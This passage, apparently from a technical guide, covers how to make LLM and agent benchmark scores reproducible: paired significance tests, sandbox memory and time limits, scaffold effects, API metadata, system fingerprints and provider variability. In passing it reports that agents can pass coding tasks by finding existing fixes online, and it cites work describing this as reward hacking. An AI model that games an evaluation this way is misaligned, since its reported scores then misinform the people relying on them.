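McNemar's test uses only the 17 questions on which the engines disagree. If neither engine had an advantage, each of these would be equally likely to favour A or B, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact p-value is the probability that 17 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 5, in either direction:

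p = 2 × [C(17,0) + C(17,1) + … + C(17,5)] / 2¹⁷ ≈ 0.14

where C(17,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 17 questions. Chance alone would produce such a split about one time in seven, so this is weak evidence that A is better. A split of 13 to 4 would give a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

A high p-value does not show that the engines are equivalent. The standard error of the paired difference is 2.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to +7.6 points, and engine B could still be losing seven points. The interval would be about twice as wide if the evaluator had only the two total scores, which is a good reason to save each question's result.

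The test gives a much clearer result for the gap that Pape and colleagues found between Ollama and transformers when running the DeepSeek model on GSM8K. Even if all of the roughly 361 changed answers had switched between right and wrong, the 219-problem gap would mean a split of about 290 to 71, which is far too uneven to be chance.

With several runs per engine, the evaluator can average each question's results for each engine, subtract one average from the other, and calculate the standard error from the 198 differences. Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models this way in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that the variation between repeated answers usually contributes more to the error than the choice of questions, so averaging is often worth the extra runs. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models with one run each must differ by about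 11 points for the difference to be significant if results aren't paired by question. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

### Repeating the test in other environments

Repeating a test with different seeds on one machine shows how much the score varies on that machine, but not how it would change on another GPU or engine. To measure that, the evaluator has to repeat the test in several environments and report the variation between environments separately from the variation between runs in the same environment.

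Suppose someone runs a test five times in each of four environments, with new seeds every time. Within an environment, the scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The four average scores have a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Some of that is luck, because averages of five runs would vary by 2.5/√5, or 1.1 points, even if the environments were equivalent. Removing this part leaves

√(1.8² − 1.1²) ≈ 1.4 points

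as the estimated effect of the environment. With only four environments the estimate is very rough, but it tells the evaluator something that more runs on one machine could not. If the number under the square root is negative, the data show no effect beyond luck.

The same reasoning applies to the Qwen reasoning model's AIME'24 scores in BF16, for which Yuan and colleagues found standard deviations of 1.7 points with 16 random samples per problem and 0.4 points with 64. They attribute this variation largely to numerical precision. But if the difficulty of the 30 problems is spread evenly, as in Miller's example, new random samples alone would produce standard deviations of about 1.9 and 0.9 points. Rounding may therefore have had much the same effect on the score as changing the seed, and no other.

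Averaging repeated runs doesn't correct a fault that consistently raises or lowers a score. Ollama, for example, gave the DeepSeek model the same low GSM8K score with every seed. Averaging Ollama's score with those of five other engines would have reduced the error but hidden its cause. If one environment's score is many points away from the others, the evaluator should look for a wrong setting before including it in an average.

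### Whether an exact repeat is worth having

An exact repeat of a run adds no information about the model's ability. The Qwen reasoning model's greedy AIME'24 results on A100s ranged from 11 to 16 correct answers. A deterministic mode could make any one of those scores repeat on every run, and a reader who saw 16 twice might wrongly take the second run as confirmation of the first. Averaging over varied runs is therefore a better way to estimate how good a model is than making runs deterministic.

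Exact repetition is more useful for finding faults, such as a library update that affects the calculation. Ordinary BF16 runs vary too much for a changed token to be evidence of a fault. In ten of the twelve combinations that Cooper and colleagues tested, runs on the same GPU differed in 6% to 25% of comparisons. Exact repetition also lets an auditor replay a disputed answer to check whether the model produced it. Gond and colleagues give evaluations, safety audits and regression tests as the main cases that need exact repetition.

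Evaluators can also combine the two approaches by running a test in deterministic mode with ten different seeds. Each run is then repeatable, and the average is still informative. If deterministic mode takes 34% longer, ten deterministic runs take about as long as thirteen ordinary ones. In the earlier example with 198 questions, the standard error for those questions would be 0.8 points with ten runs and 0.7 with thirteen, a small loss of precision in exchange for being able to replay any answer.

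The case for exact repetition is weaker when the runs have to match on different types of GPU, since the extra computing time for the slower arithmetic could go to many more ordinary runs. Two laboratories that want to compare scores would usually do better to average. Yuan and colleagues likewise recommend random sampling with several runs for anyone with enough computing resources, reporting the mean accuracy, the average answer length and error bars. For a single greedy run, they recommend FP32. FP32 makes the score much easier to reproduce, but a score on 198 questions would still have a standard error of about three points as a measure of the model's wider ability.

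## Recording the machine an agent works on

An agent depends on two environments. The inference engine generates the model's text in one, and the agent's commands run in the other, an isolated sandbox that is usually a container. In a typical coding test, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it in the sandbox and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. Epoch AI, a research group that runs and collects benchmarks, describes each task in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, as a folder containing an instruction, a container environment and a test script.

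The sandbox can determine whether a sound approach succeeds. An agent may fail because the container ran out of memory while installing a library, or pass because it found the answer online. The evaluator usually builds and starts the sandbox, so the old practice of collecting the details automatically works well here.

| Item | What to save |
|---|---|
| Container image | Digest, plus the tools and packages present after the scaffold has installed its own |
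| Processor, memory and disk | Guaranteed amounts, hard limits, and the software that enforces them |
| Time | Limits per task and per command, and how grading treats unfinished work |
| Network | Addresses the sandbox can reach during set-up, the agent's work and grading |
| Concurrency | Number of sandboxes running at once, and the machines they share |
| Scaffold | Version or commit, prompts, tools, reasoning effort, token limits, retry rules |
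| Outcomes | Every task that crashed, timed out or never ran, with the original error |

*Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, recommends that leaderboards require the model, the scaffold version, a hash of the environment and the dataset version. That is a good minimum, but a hash of the container image does not cover the resource limits, because the evaluator sets those when starting the container.

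### Memory limits and how the system enforces them

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) began when the company's engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on Google's Kubernetes service and got scores that did not match the official leaderboard. Infrastructure errors affected up to 6% of tasks, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model.

The cause was how the system enforced the limits. Container software uses two memory values, a guaranteed amount and a threshold above which it kills the container. Terminal-Bench recommended one amount per task, and Anthropic's set-up used it for both values, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run that was going well. The leaderboard's sandbox provider let containers exceed the amount temporarily. Two environment records could therefore both list 4 GB of memory even though the tests enforced that limit differently.

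Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit, keeping the model, scaffold and tasks the same. The table shows three of these settings.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Up to 3 times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
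| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Tripling the limit prevented many crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit made the test easier. Between these two settings, errors fell by 1.6 points while the success rate rose by nearly 4, so avoided crashes can explain less than half of the gain. The rest presumably came from approaches that need a lot of memory. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages. With a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, but a model that writes the mathematics itself using only the standard library can still succeed.

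The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where agents fix problems in real software projects. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. The engineers saw an effect in the same direction with several Anthropic models but did not test other companies' models rigorously. They recommend specifying both the guaranteed amount and the kill threshold for each task, and being sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and matched.

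Terminal-Bench's maintainers later used Anthropic's method to set the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0. They also changed how they number releases. Any adjustment to the agent's resources now requires a change to the first digit of the version number, and a change to that digit means that evaluators must rerun their tests.

Evaluators who rent sandboxes from a service can choose which limits to request, but they can't always control how the service applies them. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), notes that Docker and Daytona, two systems for running the tasks, differ in how they enforce memory limits, separate files and connect to networks. The record should therefore name the system and its version.

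Extra processors can also cause problems. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes repairing a large set of coding tasks. During grading, a testing tool that chose its own number of parallel workers started up to 128 of them on small test files and crashed, so the team capped the number at four.

### Time limits

Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI scaffold to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code, though the two ran different sets of models.

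At the standard time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's own. With time limits up to 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared, and a 30-point gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5. Terminus-2 was mostly just slower, but a reader who knew the scaffold and not the time limit could easily have concluded that it was worse at solving the tasks.

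A time limit also makes the score depend on how fast the model's server responds. With a 15-minute limit, an agent that spent all its time generating text could write 54,000 tokens at 60 tokens per second, but only 27,000 at half that speed. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates seemed to change with the time of day, probably because of API traffic, but they did not measure the effect. Saving the start and end time of every model request and command would show how long each took.

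The rule for grading unfinished work can affect a score just as much. Dan and colleagues gave each task 50 minutes and graded whatever code changes existed at the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the deadline on 78 of 642 tasks but passed 65 of those 78. If timeouts had counted as failures, its score would have been about 84.7% instead of 94.9%.

### The scaffold

According to Epoch AI, switching the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems, changes scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking (apparently in percentage points). Epoch AI considers the choice of scaffold the largest influence within the benchmark's set-up. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code.

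The scaffold also affects how many tokens an agent uses. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compares two published Terminal-Bench 2.0 results for Claude Opus 4.5. The model used 256.9 million input tokens and scored 52.1% with one scaffold, and used 3.9 million and scored 57.8% with the other.

Some reported scaffold effects may be partly luck. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems. Even with the same model and scaffold, the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) points out that many scaffold comparisons use single runs, which can't show how much the score varies by chance. Its experiments found no scaffold consistently best. Some pairings of model and scaffold had a real effect, but its direction depended on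 the model.

Poor integration can produce a much larger gap. The same paper cites a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the code connecting the scaffold to the benchmark) and 73.4% with a full one. The adapter's commit therefore belongs in the record along with the scaffold's version.

Dan and colleagues ran three models on all 642 tasks with three scaffolds. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. They calculate that the scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model. The 0.3% figure understates how much scaffolds matter. Most of the variation is between tasks and between attempts, so even Inkling's 7.5-point gap explains only about 1% of the variance in its own results. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 also solved over 95% of the tasks with every scaffold,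 which left little room for a difference. Epoch AI likewise says that scaffolds matter most for weaker models.

A scaffold can also change the sandbox. Two of the three scaffolds put a version of Node, a program for running JavaScript, on the agent's path that differed from the grader's. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt a component with its own version of Node and the grader then crashed. The image digest alone would not have revealed the mismatch, so the list of tools should come from the sandbox after the scaffold is installed.

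A scaffold's settings are harder to collect when the scaffold is a commercial product. Epoch AI notes that some agent tools set or adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways the evaluator cannot see or correct. These products also change between releases, as Claude Code did in March and April 2026, so the record should include the exact version.

### How much the sandbox matters

Epoch AI considers the sandbox's effect moderate compared with the scaffold's, and usually small unless agents can cheat or something is broken. Anthropic's SWE-bench result fits this well, since 1.54 points is far less than the scaffold's 11 or 15. The Terminal-Bench result fits less well, because going from three times the recommended resources to no limit added nearly 4 points even though few infrastructure errors were left to fix. Epoch AI's view seems right for tasks that need little memory, but it seems to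 understate the effect on tasks in which agents install large packages or compile big programs.

Even across Anthropic's moderate settings, the spread was just under 2 points, which is enough to reverse two neighbours on a leaderboard.

### Missing runs and mistakes in the set-up

Infrastructure problems sometimes keep tasks out of the score. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. Suppose a model solves 330 of those 477, or 69.2%. Its score on the full set could be anywhere from 66.0%, if it failed all 23 missing problems, to 70.6%, if it solved them all. If the record lists the missing problems, another evaluator can at least test a different model on the same 477 and compare the scores.

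Rules for repeating failed runs need the same care. In their scaffold comparison, Dan and colleagues repeated an attempt once if it hit the time limit or crashed for infrastructure reasons without a passing grade. They ran the repeat with fewer sandboxes at once and counted its result instead. Because they repeated only failed attempts, this could raise a score but not lower it. They applied the rule to every combination of model and scaffold, which keeps the comparison reasonably fair, but someone who allowed no repeats should expect somewhat lower scores.

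Evaluators also make mistakes when they build the sandbox. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to break into a simulated company network. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs that finished. AISI disclosed that a setup error had given the models more starting access than intended, so readers know that the success rates apply to an attacker with that extra access.

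A configuration file might not reveal such an error, because it describes the sandbox the evaluator meant to build. A short script that starts each run by listing what the agent can actually reach is more likely to catch it.

### What lies outside the sandbox

**The live web.** Internet access can change a score more than any memory limit, because many coding tasks come from public projects where someone has already fixed the problem. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes tests in which the coding company Cursor restricted internet access and removed the project's later history from the sandbox. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Cursor made both changes together, so the figures don't show how much of the drop came from restricting internet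 access.

The record should state what network access was allowed at each stage of a run. Dan and colleagues allowed open access during set-up and grading, because 32 tasks download something at those stages, but let the agent reach only the model. An evaluator who allows browsing can save the list of blocked sites, the pages the agent opened and the time of each visit. These records are enough to check for copied answers but not to repeat the run, because the pages and search results will change.

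**Package mirrors.** Terminal-Bench 2.0 used fixed container images, but some tasks still downloaded packages or data while running, and those downloads could change while the image digests stayed the same. When Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, it reported that such changes had affected nine of the 89 tasks. Buchanan and colleagues later put the number at 12.

Heavy use can also make downloads fail. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes running so many Terminal-Bench tasks in parallel that package registries started refusing requests. The developers stored their own copies of the files for seven tasks, which greatly reduced the failures. An evaluator can also record the hashes of such copies. For downloads that remain live, the evaluator can run each task's reference solution just before the evaluation and save the outcome. If that known correct solution fails, the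 agent's failure on the same task is little evidence of the model's ability.

**Hosted tools.** Some scaffolds offer web search or other tools that run on a company's servers. Blocking the sandbox's network does not block these tools, so Dan and colleagues had to switch them off separately. If a test needs them, the evaluator can log each request and response, but won't know which version of the search engine ran or what its index contained.

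## Recording what a model API reveals about itself

Nobody outside the provider can hash the weights of a model behind a managed API or run nvidia-smi on the machines that serve it, so most of the record has to come from the requests and responses.

The model's name is a poor substitute for a record of the set-up, even when the weights are public. Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that an API user is calling a service, which they define by its model variant, provider, protocol, usable context length, price, speed, reliability and time of measurement. Of the 29 providers listed by AI Ping, their company's API service, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1 in late 2025. Prices tended to stay close to the developer's, while speed, context length and error messages varied more, so a normal price is little evidence of a normal set-up.

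### What to save with each request

| What to save | What it helps to find |
|---|---|
| Model name requested and model name returned | An alias, or an answer from a substitute model |
| Web address, type of API, region | Differences between a provider's interfaces and data centres |
| API version and client library version | Changes in how the software builds requests and reads responses |
| Times of sending, first token and last token | Changes in speed, and which version of an alias answered |
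| Every parameter, including those left unset | Changed defaults |
| Service tier requested and returned | A faster or cheaper mode with its own set-up |
| Response ID, request ID and headers | The provider's own log of the request, if it agrees to look |
| Token counts for input, reasoning, output and cache | Hidden limits, reduced reasoning, added text |
| Stop reason, errors and retries | Answers lost to limits, filters or overload |
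| System fingerprint, if there is one | Some changes to the backend |

The returned model name matters because it can differ from the requested one. Anthropic's *Messages*, the reference page for its main API, describes an option that passes a request to another model if the first one declines it for policy reasons. The option is off by default, but a safety test run with it on could mix answers from two models. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, the requested name is the one the customer gave their deployment, so it may not identify a model.

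The type of API can affect the score too. Most providers accept requests in the format of OpenAI's older interface, Chat Completions, and many also have their own format. Epoch AI notes that the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the OpenAI-style one on tau-bench, a test of tool use in customer service. OpenAI reports that its newer interface, the Responses API, improves results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%.

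A service tier is a choice of speed and price. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, the tier that handles a request may differ from the one requested. If the request set a tier, the response reports the one actually used. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes one tier as up to 14 times faster than standard. A model running that much faster very probably has a different serving stack.

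Li and colleagues calculate speed by dividing the number of output tokens by the time between the first and last tokens. If the first of 9,000 tokens arrives after 2 seconds and the last after 152, the speed is 60 tokens per second. A lasting jump in speed suggests that something has changed but doesn't identify the cause, since new chips and lighter traffic can both raise speed. Evaluators need to time the tokens themselves because the timestamp in a Chat Completions response records only when the response was created, to the nearest second.

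Recording stop reasons helps evaluators distinguish a model's failures from the service's. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* lists 17 stop-reason values, including ones for reaching the output limit, triggering a safety filter, reciting a source and writing a malformed tool call. If a filter blocks the prompt itself, the response contains no answer and the API gives the reason in another field. In a streamed response, Google sends that field only in the first piece, so software that keeps only the last piece will record an empty answer with no explanation.

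The simplest policy is to save every response whole. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the object returned by the Responses API includes many of the request's settings, such as the output limit, the reasoning options and the list of tools. A saved response can therefore record values the evaluator never set. OpenAI stores these responses for at least 30 days by default, which is useful after a crash but too short for an archive.

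### What stays hidden

None of these fields identifies the chips, the driver, the inference engine, the number format, the batch size or the machine that handled the request. The tokenizer and chat template are usually hidden too, so evaluators can save the messages they send but not the token IDs the model receives.

Instructions added by the provider are a particular problem because a sentence before the user's message can change an answer much more than rounding does. In November 2026, OpenAI released healthcare versions of several models with a harness for clinical questions, which customers at least know exists. For an open-weight model, the evaluator can check for undisclosed additions by counting the tokens after applying the public chat template and comparing the total with the provider's input count. If the provider's count is always 40 tokens higher, the provider has probably added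 something. A matching count is weaker evidence that nothing was added, because the provider decides what to count.

Evaluators have also lost access to some settings. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature or top-p and doesn't return logprobs, so an evaluator can't request greedy decoding or see how close two tokens were in probability. Only the provider could fill in the rest of the record, for example with a signed report of its stack.

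### The system fingerprint

In November 2023, OpenAI partly addressed this problem by adding a seed parameter to Chat Completions for two models and a system fingerprint to the responses. *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (OpenAI, 2023) describes the fingerprint as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration options on OpenAI's servers. The fingerprint would change when the user changed the request parameters or when OpenAI updated the numerical configuration, which it might do "a few times a year". If the seed, parameters and fingerprint all matched across requests, the outputs would "mostly be identical".

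This would have been very useful for an environment record. An evaluator could have compared the hidden parts of two set-ups without learning what was in either, much as two people can use hashes to compare files they can't show each other.

OpenAI's own demonstration did not match the description. OpenAI asked GPT-3.5 Turbo five times for a short news item about a journey to Mars, with a seed of 123 and a temperature of 0. All five responses had the same fingerprint, but they contained four different texts, from 72 to 113 tokens long. Five earlier responses, generated without a seed and at a temperature of 0.7, had differed more, and OpenAI concluded that the seed made the outputs much more consistent. But lowering the temperature to 0 would have made the outputs more alike even without a seed. The fingerprint was also the same in both sets, although the parameters had changed.

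Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* gives a cleaner example because it keeps the temperature at 0.7 and changes only the seed. Without a seed, the model wrote three different short stories about the origin of the universe. With the seed set to 42, its first two stories were identical and the third diverged after two sentences. Microsoft warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match, and that longer outputs are less repeatable.

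The likely reason is that a fingerprint describes a configuration, while the logits also depend on the batch size, which can change at every step.

Users soon found that one model could also have several fingerprints at once. In April 2024, a developer who wanted to track model updates posted logs on OpenAI's forum under the title *AI model fingerprints are not unique*. In 100 calls to gpt-4-turbo, 54 responses had one fingerprint, 32 a second, 10 a third and 4 a fourth. The fingerprint still varied when the seed was fixed. OpenAI was presumably running several configurations, and the caller couldn't choose between them.

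With those proportions, the chance that two calls have the same fingerprint is

0.54² + 0.32² + 0.10² + 0.04² ≈ 0.41

so most pairs of calls would not match even if OpenAI had changed nothing. A fingerprint that appears on 4% of responses also has about a 66% chance of not appearing in ten calls. If it then turns up in the next ten, the evaluator may think that the backend has changed. Comparing the mix of fingerprints over a hundred or more calls is much safer than comparing single values.

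The mix changed more often than a few times a year. When the developer repeated the calls on 29 April, every fingerprint for the five models tested was new, including those for a version of gpt-4-turbo that was less than three weeks old. On the same day, another user reported a fingerprint for one of these models that had not appeared in the developer's 100 calls. The fingerprint may have depended on the data centre or the account. Other models returned no fingerprint because OpenAI had introduced the field only for newer ones.

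Answers can differ between runs even when the fingerprints match, and a different fingerprint doesn't prove that anything has changed since the last run. Still, if none of the earlier fingerprints appear in a new run, that is a good reason to look for differences in the scores.

### Which APIs still return one

| API | System fingerprint | Other information about what answered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Chat Completions | Optional field, deprecated | Model name, service tier |
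| OpenAI, Responses | None | Model name, service tier |
| Azure OpenAI, Chat Completions | Yes, as a preview feature | Model name |
| Google Cloud | None | Model version, type of traffic |
| Anthropic | None in its sample response | Model name |

OpenAI has deprecated both the seed and the fingerprint in Chat Completions, though its documentation still describes the seed as a beta feature. For new projects, OpenAI recommends the Responses API, which has neither. GPT-6 Astra can call tools only through the Responses API, so an agent test of that model can't collect a fingerprint.

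Microsoft's description of the two features is still marked as a preview and applies to its older developer portal. Anthropic's API has no seed parameter, and the company warns that results will not be fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0. A sample response from Anthropic includes an ID, a model name, a stop reason and token counts, but nothing that identifies the backend. The request includes an API version, written as a date, which fixes the message format but not the model.

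Because many companies copied the Chat Completions format, responses from other providers, such as DeepSeek or xAI, may include a fingerprint field. An evaluator can make a few dozen test calls to see whether the field is there, whether it is ever empty and how many values it takes. Each provider decides what its fingerprint covers, so fingerprints from two companies can't be compared.

### Names that move and models that disappear

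OpenAI's chat-latest is an alias for the newest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI updated it on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. An evaluation that ran from 23 to 25 November could have tested two models under one name. The time of each request shows whether it came before or after an update, but the changelog entries for these updates don't identify the exact model behind the alias.

A model described as a "snapshot" is not always a fixed version. In its changelog, OpenAI calls chat-latest a snapshot but promises to update it regularly. Older names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 contain a date, which identifies them as fixed versions. Newer names such as gpt-6-astra do not, so the evaluator has to look up whether the name can later point to a different version and save the answer. For example, gpt-5.6 is an alias for gpt-5.6-sol.

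The software around a model can change even when the model's name always refers to the same weights. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI corrected an image-encoding bug without changing the model names and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

Providers eventually shut their models down. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 11 December 2026 as the last day for the GPT-5 snapshot of August 2025 and the o3 snapshot of April 2025, so a GPT-5 score published at launch can be repeated for about 16 months. The original GPT-4 and o1 models were due to be shut down on 23 October. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give only two weeks for preview models. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after the shutdown date.

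Once a provider retires a model, no environment record makes a rerun possible. Saved responses then become more valuable, because evaluators can still regrade them if someone finds a mistake in the answer key. Between the retirement announcement and the shutdown, an evaluator can also run the old model and its replacement on the same questions with the same software, which helps relate later scores to earlier ones. Evaluators should keep copies of these files outside the provider's platform, since that can close too. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its own evaluation platform to shut down on 30 November 2026.

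Anyone who has kept an open-weight model's files can still run it after the last provider stops offering it. In Li and colleagues' data, customers were still using Qwen2.5-72B after newer Qwen models had come out, so providers may also have a commercial reason to keep an old model available.

### The same model through many providers

Around the end of 2025, Epoch AI tested how much the choice of provider matters. It ran five open models on GPQA Diamond through many providers and averaged four runs for each. The models were gpt-oss-120b (at three levels of reasoning effort), GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2. After an error, the software retried the question up to three times before counting it as wrong. OpenRouter, a popular router, paid for the runs that went through its platform.

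Scores differed between providers for every model, by amounts that varied from model to model. With four runs, a small gap proves little. In the earlier example of a model that scores 75% on these 198 questions, the standard error for four runs was 1.3 points, so two identical services could easily differ by three. But Epoch AI also looked at the responses and found specific faults:

- **Rate limits.** Some providers refused requests because too many had arrived, especially for GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter. This lowered their scores substantially.
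- **Cut-off answers.** Some responses were empty or stopped early without reaching the output limit.
- **Lower limits than advertised.** Three providers cut answers off below the limit set in the request, although they advertised a higher one.
- **Limits too low for the test.** gpt-oss-120b sometimes needs more than 32,000 tokens for a question, which several providers didn't allow. Epoch AI left them out of the comparison.
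- **A lost setting.** Requests for gpt-oss-120b on Amazon Bedrock went through OpenRouter, and the reasoning effort did not arrive correctly. The model performed the same at all three levels.

If rate limits had made a third of all attempts fail at random, all four attempts at a question would have failed only about 1% of the time. The scores fell substantially, so the rate-limit errors must have come in stretches long enough that the retries failed too. Longer waits between retries would probably have gotten answers to many of those questions. Epoch AI doesn't normally count such errors as wrong answers in its published results, but it did here because it was testing the providers.

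The last three faults would have shown up in the responses but not in a log of requested settings, because the requests were correct. Before paying for a full run, an evaluator can send a few questions and check whether long answers all stop at the same length and whether "high" effort uses more reasoning tokens than "low".

Epoch AI concluded that, of the choices in how to access a model, the provider causes the most variation in scores, particularly for open models. When it varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss-120b, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, no more than the variation it saw with one unchanged set-up. Providers also served the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Evaluators tend to test a model in its first weeks, when providers are still fixing bugs, so the date of a run can matter as much as the provider.

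When gpt-oss-120b was new, its results on the 2025 AIME problems already differed between hosts, even though each result was an average of 32 runs. Artificial Analysis made the comparison, and Willison (2025) drew attention to it in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*.

The developer's own API is a natural reference, but Epoch AI points out that it often has weaker data security than third-party services, so someone with a private set of questions may not want to send them there. They would then have to check another provider first, by trying to reproduce a score the developer has published on public questions.

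### Routers

Routers are popular because they save money and time. Li and colleagues calculated that choosing among providers, rather than calling the developers directly, cut the cost of Qwen3-32B by 37.8% and raised the average speed of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90%. Their calculations did not measure whether the answers were equally good.

In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) measured how routing affects repeated answers. Social scientists who use models to classify text are often advised to choose an open-weight model and set the temperature to 0. The researchers followed that advice through OpenRouter, asking eight models to label the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos. They classified each sentence 100 times, using 33 providers in all. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of the sentences got the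 same label every time, while the labels were perfectly reproducible on the researchers' own hardware.

The problem is smaller than these percentages suggest for someone who labels each sentence only once. If a sentence gets an unusual label on 1% of calls, the chance of 100 identical labels is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model could therefore fail this test on most sentences and still give the usual label 99 times out of 100. Longer answers would diverge more often than these short labels.

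More surprisingly, for five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within single providers rather than from switching between them. Restricting a router to one provider, which OpenRouter allows, would not have removed that variation. The restriction is still worthwhile because faults like a low output limit affect only some providers, and because the record can then name the company that answered. An evaluator who lets the router choose can use the logged provider names to compare scores by provider afterwards, but the comparison is fair only if the router didn't send harder questions to particular providers.

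A router also adds software between the evaluator and the model. The lost setting on Bedrock is an example, and some of the faults Epoch AI found with the provider Fireworks appeared when requests went through OpenRouter. The record should say whether each request went directly to the provider or through a router. Higton and colleagues recommend publishing the raw responses with the fullest available metadata.

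### An example record for an API run

This record is for an invented run of 198 science questions on GPT-6 Astra. "Sent" marks values from the evaluator's request, and "returned" marks values from the provider's response. The other two labels mean the same as in the earlier record.

| Field | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested | gpt-6-astra | Sent |
| Model returned | gpt-6-astra in all 198 responses | Returned |
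| API and address | Responses API, version 1, global address, no router | Sent |
| Evaluator's packages | Full list, hash 5f0d…b2 | Harvested |
| Time of the run | 14 November 2026, 09:02 to 09:47 UTC | Harvested |
| Prompts | 198 request texts, hash 71c4…e8 | Sent |
| Reasoning effort | High | Sent |
| Output limit | 64,000 tokens | Sent |
| Temperature and top-p | Not set, as the model accepts no custom values | Sent |
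| Service tier | Default | Returned |
| Response IDs | 198, saved with the full responses | Returned |
| Token counts | 51,300 input, 1,742,000 output | Returned |
| Stop reasons | 196 finished, 2 reached the output limit | Returned |
| Errors | 5 refusals for rate limits, all successful on the second attempt | Harvested |
| System fingerprint | – | Unknown |
| Region and machines | – | Unknown |
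| Type and number of chips | – | Unknown |
| Driver and libraries | – | Unknown |
| Inference engine | – | Unknown |
| Hash of the weights | – | Unknown |
| Number format | – | Unknown |
| Tokenizer and chat template | – | Unknown |
| Instructions added by the provider | – | Unknown |
| Batch size at each step | – | Unknown |

Ten of the 24 fields are unknown, compared with two of 21 in the record for the self-hosted model. The "returned" values are also weaker evidence than harvested ones, because the provider reports them and the evaluator can't inspect the machines to confirm them.

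Suppose a second run in January gets nine fewer questions right. If the request hashes, effort and output limit match and no requests failed, the evaluator can rule out a mistake on their own side. They can't tell from the record whether the provider changed one of the ten unknown fields or the score fell by chance. But if 15 answers reached the output limit instead of 2, the model is writing longer answers, and the evaluator can rerun those 15 questions with a higher limit to see how many of the lost marks it recovers.

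## Testing whether the model behind an API has changed

An evaluator whose score falls by nine questions between November and January can't look inside the provider's servers, but they can test whether the service still answers as it did before. The test requires output saved at the earlier date, so they have to plan for it in advance. Anthropic has described six faults and changes from 2025 and 2026 in unusual detail, so it is possible to check how much an evaluator could have learned about them from an ordinary log of requests and responses.

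### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults made some of Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces them to request routing, a server configuration and a compiler.

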